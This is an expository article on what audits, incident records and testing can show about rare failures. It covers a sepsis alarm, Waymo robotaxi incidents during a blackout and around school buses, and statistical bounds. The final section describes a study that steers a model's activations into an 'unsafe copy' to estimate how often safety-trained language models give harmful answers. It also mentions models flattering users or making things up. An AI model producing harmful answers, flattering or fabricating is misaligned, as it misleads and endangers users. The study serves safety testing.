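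Scores still differed between sites after local fitting. Michigan's and Oregon's data came from large referral centres, where fewer than half of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay is harder to predict, which may explain the lower scores there more than the model's unfamiliarity with the patients does. The thresholds also differed so much that Michigan's alarm would have caught fewer than 60 percent of cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

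As the last row of the table shows, the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis in that time. If the model catches 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, it catches 42 percent of all cases.

The rate of useful alarms depends on whether we count patients or scores, and on the time window. At Emory, a quarter of flagged patients developed sepsis during their stay. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 4 percent of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. Across the four systems, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 such scores to find one case in that window. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours reduces the workload but doesn't make the alarms more accurate.

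The first version failed to recognise sepsis reliably, and procedure failed too, because health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. More than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025. The audit's definition of sepsis is also a weakness, because it relies on doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. It leaves out untreated cases, and when an alarm prompts those orders, they can help the case count as sepsis and the alarm count as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when the new version came in, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

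### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself,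 and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it.

The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold.

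These cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, and that the confirmation routine, which dates from the company's early deployment, had worked in smaller power cuts. The scale was new, because hundreds of cars needed the same help at once and there weren't enough people to give it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

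That seems right on the whole, though the cars wouldn't have sent requests if the software had been certain what to do. Waymo staff now get an internal alert when requests about dark signals surge, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests. San Francisco reports an earlier hotline problem during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

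### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the following month and described it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

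Waymo explained the failure in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had correctly stopped or were stopping for the bus. But the software also has a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, it sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

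In these cases the car first responded to the bus correctly, then failed in prediction and planning. School buses were also familiar, since Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of them a week. The change was in the software, so this failure, though serious, is poor evidence for the limit claim.

A later incident differed in that the software was uncertain and the human check on it failed. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus on January 12, 2026, and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally.

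The November 2025 correction may therefore have fixed only one of several causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools count nine violations going back to May 2025, which is three months before the faulty release. According to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), Waymo also met with the Austin school district to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that recognizing the signals was part of the problem.

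In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the correction. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny based on the filing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

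### What incident records can and can't show

One incident proves that a failure is possible. If investigators get the logs, they can also learn how it happened, as the recall notice shows. But calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times the failure could have happened, and incident records rarely include that number.

NHTSA found that most incidents came after the correction, which shows that violations continued but not that the correction did nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and the new inquiry opened almost a year after it. If the correction prevented two-thirds of the violations, nine school months at a third of the old rate would still produce more incidents than two months at the full rate.

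Waymo's comparison with human drivers has the same gap. The company says it is safer than people around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. Waymo's cars did so about two dozen times there in roughly half a school year. If people committed 5,000 violations in the same period, the two rates would be equal if Waymo's cars made up about half a percent of encounters with school buses. Waymo would be doing better than people only if its share were larger. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses "thousands" of times a week nationally, but the comparison needs the figures for Austin.

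The number of recorded incidents also depends on who is recording them. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it had a single media report, but it judged from the two million miles Waymo's cars drove each week that there had probably been other incidents. Five weeks later, an email by Topka (2025) in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* cited 19 incidents in Austin alone, where school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. During the power cut, San Francisco recorded 42 incidents, while Waymo logged 1,593 long stops. The city says its count is far too low because staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo says its count includes ordinary traffic delays, so dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 dark signals would give a meaningless rate.

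Successes on unusual inputs, such as a car handling a strange junction well, mostly go unrecorded. The public learned about the 7,000 crossings only because Waymo was answering criticism. A collection of incidents will therefore make any system look worse at handling unfamiliar inputs than it is, and it can't show by how much.

The sepsis audit avoids most of this because it includes every eligible visit, whether or not the alarm went off. The researchers could calculate detection and false-alarm rates, compare two versions on the same patients, and see how much the results varied by site. An equivalent audit of driverless cars would include every encounter with a stopped school bus, even the uneventful ones, and have an independent reviewer check a random sample.

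### How many clean tests a rare fault requires

Even a good audit will miss a fault that is rare enough. If a system fails with probability p each time it is used, and the uses are independent, the chance that n tests reveal nothing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, the probability that 300 tests all pass is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the fault is rarer than that takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, found by setting 0.9999ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n = ln 0.05/ln 0.9999. If the fault did occur once in 10,000 uses or more often, that many tests would all pass at most 5 percent of the time. In general, n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n. If one test fails, establishing the same bound of one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests.

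Such a bound can still allow many failures. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day and fails on just under one in 10,000 of them gives almost 100 bad answers a day.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of actual use. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a car's test crossings has a dark traffic light, and that the car passes all 30,000 tests. Only about 30 of those tests involved a dark light, so the upper bound on the failure rate at dark lights is about 10 percent. If a power cut then darkens the lights at one crossing in ten, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100, a hundred times the bound calculated from all 30,000 tests. In general, if no kind of situation is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the bound rises by at most a factor of k. The tests give no bound on the failure rate in situations that never occurred in them.

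The assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong. During the power cut, a car's chance of getting stuck depended on how many others were requesting help, so testing a single car would never have revealed the problem. Some of the robotaxis also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that this is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent.

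Changing the system also weakens earlier evidence about it. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the fault that made cars drive past school buses came with a release a month later, so it couldn't have shown up in those miles.

### Estimating rare answers from language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a single test can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models, without trying to bypass the safety training. Another model judged the answers. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer when each model gave its most predictable answer, and the share that got at least one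 harmful answer in 10,000 random attempts.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the rare cases in the right-hand column could be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly labeled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would, through those errors alone, flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests. The judge's error rate on Phi-4 and Olmo must have been lower than that.

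Generating 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an established method for estimating rare events. They first make an unsafe copy of the model. To do this, they compare its average internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, and add the difference to its activations while it writes. The copy gives harmful answers much more often. They then correct for this by weighting each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

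estimated risk = (1/k) Σ hᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers sampled from the copy, and hᵢ is 1 if the judge calls answer xᵢ harmful and 0 if not. The original model writes that answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the copy writes it with probability q(xᵢ). Both can be calculated because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next.

Suppose only one harmful answer is possible, and the original model gives it once in 10,000 times and the copy once in 5. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful. Each has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/5) = 1/2,000, so the estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If we sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, we would see no harmful answer 95 percent of the time.

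A copy that differs too much from the original gives erratic weights. The researchers therefore blended the copy's word choices with the original's, or switched to the original after the first few words, and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for risks of around 1 in 10,000. The method also matched or beat ordinary sampling at estimating how often two of the models flattered users or made things up. But the comparison becomes very rough at about the level where the method would be most useful, because 10,000 ordinary answers contain only about one harmful answer if the risk is 1 in 10,000. The researchers also excluded from the comparison any question for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates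 are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and nobody has confirmed those by direct counting.

The estimate also depends on whether the copy can fail in the same ways as the original. If the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never gives, a few hundred samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low without looking unreliable. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which most outside testers of commercial models don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem for models whose parameters testers can't access. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, on models that don't reason at length before answering.

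Small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about 1 in a million, but for the worst rephrasing it was 19 percent. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk will be low when another user words the request differently.

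To deal with this, Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for many wordings and used the results to predict the worst case among new ones. If a share s of the tested wordings has a risk above some level, the chance that at least one of n new wordings does is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 1 percent and there are 100 new wordings, that is 63 percent. The researchers based their predictions on a random 30 percent of the rephrased requests, and the predictions were reliable when checked on the other 70 percent. Because the split was random, both groups came from the same distribution. Real users may ask in ways that Grok-3 never would, and the researchers say a realistic model of what users ask would be an extremely valuable next step.
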